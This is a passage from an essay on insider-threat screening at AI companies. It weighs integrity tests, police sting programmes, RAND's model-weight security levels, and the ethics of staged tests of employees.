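The earlier team and the test publishers both objected. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, complained that the new analysis used only part of the available data. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, said the analysis had confirmed a meaningful link between test scores and misconduct, and attributed its more cautious conclusions to its limited scope.

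In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) replied that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their criteria. Strict criteria remove weak studies but can also discard useful data, so the reply explains the disagreement but doesn't fully settle it.

Later research suggests that the 1993 estimate was too high. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hire, whose scores may vary less than those of all applicants. This can make a test seem less predictive than it is, so researchers usually adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that these adjustments were often far too large. According to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, their reanalysis found that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well many hiring methods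 predict performance. Hudson Solutions also finds their argument very convincing in *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*. Both companies sell assessments, so they had little to gain from accepting it.

In 2022, Sackett and colleagues revised the estimated correlation between integrity test scores and job performance to 0.31, which is between the two earlier estimates. This does not measure how well the tests detect saboteurs, who may perform very well at their jobs.

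### What a correlation of 0.15 means for one applicant

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for jobs, and 100 of them would commit recorded misconduct if hired. Half of the applicants fail an integrity test, and the correlation between failing and later misconduct is 0.15. About 73 of the 500 people who fail would commit misconduct, compared with about 27 of the 500 who pass.

A company that hired hundreds of these people could benefit from the test, because hiring only those who passed would reduce the share who committed misconduct from 10% to about 5.5%. But someone who failed would still have about an 85% chance of behaving well, so the result is weak evidence of how any one applicant would behave.

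The test in this example catches about 73% of the offenders and fails about 48% of the honest applicants. If it worked equally well against sabotage, and one applicant in 1,000 was a future saboteur, it would reject about 650 honest people for each saboteur it kept out. An AI company that needs rare skills would struggle to hire enough people if it turned away nearly half of its honest applicants.

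Nobody knows whether the test would work that well against sabotage. Theft and absence are common enough to study, but if 1 in 1,000 new employees were a saboteur, a study of 10,000 would include only about ten. Saboteurs may also have different traits from people who steal or miss work on impulse. Personality-based tests look for poor self-control, but hiding a flaw for months takes patience. The xz contributor spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust and might have scored well for reliability.

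### Personality screening of AI staff

A company could also screen its researchers for traits such as narcissism, but these are only weakly linked to insider attacks and applicants can hide them. Combining psychological data with records of pay, performance and travel might help a security team decide whose activity to examine. But employees could reasonably see this as an invasion of privacy, and a disappointing pay review might become grounds for suspicion.

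RAND puts more emphasis on checks that continue after hiring. At its Security Level 3, people with access to model weights undergo extensive screening every six months. At Level 4, those with direct access come under a programme comparable to the one the US government uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

RAND also wants employees to report worrying behaviour. It cites a Defense Department study of people convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40% of cases, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Like CERT's findings on disgruntled employees, this figure has no comparison group of innocent staff. A company can reduce the harm of false alarms by first responding to reports with an offer of help. An engineer who has become withdrawn may have money trouble or a sick parent, and colleagues will be more willing to speak up if they expect the company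 to offer support.

### Staged tests in police forces

In a staged test, an employer creates an opportunity for misconduct and secretly watches what the employee does. Police forces have used such tests for decades. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva centre that advises on the governance of security forces, traces them to an inquiry into corruption in the New York Police Department in the early 1970s.

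Some tests target a particular person. If a colleague accuses an officer of stealing from crime scenes, investigators can fake a burglary, leave valuables there and send that officer to respond. Other tests are random, as when an actor speeds and then offers a bribe to whichever officer stops him. Police Magazine's *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018) suggests that commanders might leave cash on a park bench.

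The NYPD has also tested whether patrol officers would turn violent when provoked. In the tests that City Journal's *Good Cops* describes, undercover officers posed as suspects and shouted abuse at the patrol officers. The table compares a year of results from those tests with two sets of results that DCAF reports.

| Programme | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Police, 1999 | 90 | 37% |
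| NYPD, 2002 | 486 | 54 (11%) |
| NYPD temper tests | About 90 | 4 (about 4%) |

The New South Wales tests led to 51 criminal charges, three dismissals and ten resignations. None of these failure rates measures how common misconduct was in the whole force, because the rate depends on how tempting the test is and whom the investigators choose to test. The temper tests, for example, usually focused on officers the department already thought were hot-headed.

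A pass can also be misleading. In a review of 40 random NYPD tests from 1996, officers in 15 apparently never noticed the bait, so they passed without being tempted. Some didn't get out of the car. Random tests also tended to be simpler, which made them easier to recognise. Officers were alone in only 18% of random tests, compared with 67% of targeted ones, and a corrupt officer is less likely to take money in front of a partner.

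DCAF considers targeted tests more efficient, partly because investigators can model the test on the misconduct they already suspect. Random tests may deter more people, since even officers confident of avoiding suspicion can face one. After the NYPD introduced integrity testing, its officers reported many more attempts to bribe them. In Moldova, internal reports of corruption rose by 58%. Some officers may have reported bribes only because they suspected a test, but their reports would still have exposed real bribe attempts.

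The NYPD also introduced random tests to measure how widespread corruption was. An AI company using the same method would find too few saboteurs to estimate their base rate reliably. If one employee in 1,000 were a saboteur, a perfect test of everyone at a company with 2,000 staff would find about two, and one case more or less would greatly change the estimate.

### Does RAND recommend testing AI staff?

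RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends "occasional employee integrity testing" for AI companies starting at Security Level 4, which should stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. Level 5 also includes the testing, because it includes everything in the levels below. Level 3, the first level meant to stop insiders, doesn't include the testing.

RAND doesn't specify whether it means written or staged tests. It says that how well they predict behaviour is unclear, but that at least some forms deter misconduct. This cautious endorsement concerns theft of model weights, not sabotage. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures at the two highest levels that would harm productivity, collaboration or company culture, and secret tests of employees could easily harm all three.

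Several of RAND's other measures are clearly staged. At Level 2, the security team sends employees fake phishing messages and trains those who fall for them. At Level 3, it should preferably also stage attacks to see whether employees report them, and set up honeypots, which are attractive targets that no honest employee has a reason to touch. One example is a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when someone opens it. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots are ineffective.

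### Adapting staged tests to sabotage

A staged opportunity is less useful against sabotage than against theft. An engineer who can change training code already has an opportunity every working day and doesn't need one from the security team. A saboteur with a grievance or a political cause may not care about a bribe. Someone already working for a foreign state would probably report a fake recruiter to look loyal.

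Staged tests could still show whether employees follow the procedures that make sabotage harder. A manager could ask an engineer to approve a change without reading it, or a stranger at a conference could offer to pay for details of the company's data filters. The company would learn how many people refused and reported the request. xAI might have benefited from such a test after the first unapproved change to Grok's prompt. An engineer who approves the unread change has shown carelessness or deference, so the sensible response is training.

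Failing a staged test is also ambiguous when the bait is strong. In an invented example, one in 1,000 employees is a saboteur, and the company offers its staff a modest bribe to alter a dataset. Half of the saboteurs accept, along with one in 1,000 of everyone else. The test then produces about two false alarms per detection, far fewer than any written test could achieve. If the company instead offers a life-changing sum and 2% of the others accept, there are about 40 false alarms per detection, or about 20 if every saboteur accepts too. Most of the people falsely flagged would never have harmed the company if it hadn't approached them.

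### Consent, trust and entrapment

Entrapment is essentially persuading someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. DCAF wants legislation to prevent it and to protect police officers' privacy. Some countries ban integrity testing, and others don't accept the results as evidence in court. A private company has even less authority than a police force to tempt people into wrongdoing, and should check the law wherever its staff work. A fair test would offer only the kind of opportunity that arises in the job, without repeated requests, threats or appeals to friendship.

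Employees can't consent to a particular staged test without spoiling it, but an AI company could announce the tests in advance and keep only the timing secret, as with planted flaws in code review. It should also tell staff who approves the tests and what happens to people who fail. DCAF thinks clear communication can prevent most damage to morale, and it cites an Australian campaign with the slogan that honest officers "have nothing to fear". That is too reassuring, because an honest employee may misunderstand a staged situation, or resent the deception even after passing.

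Distrust could also make a company less safe. An engineer who has been fooled by a staged test may dismiss a real approach from a spy as another test, or hesitate to help a colleague with an unusual request. Targeted tests cause less resentment because people can see a reason for them, but they require some prior suspicion.

Managers can also misuse staged tests. DCAF warns that police officers could use them to discredit rivals. At an AI company, an executive could have someone pose as a journalist to identify potential whistleblowers, who may be the people most likely to report sabotage ordered by company leaders.

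Outside supervision reduces this danger. In 1995, New York's mayor set up the Commission to Combat Police Corruption to monitor the police department's efforts against corruption. The commission's *Fifth Annual Report* (2001) includes a review of the department's integrity tests. The commission also checked how the department had responded to earlier recommendations (*Sixth Annual Report*, 2001). An AI company's board could appoint a similar body and let it examine every test, including any the chief executive ordered.
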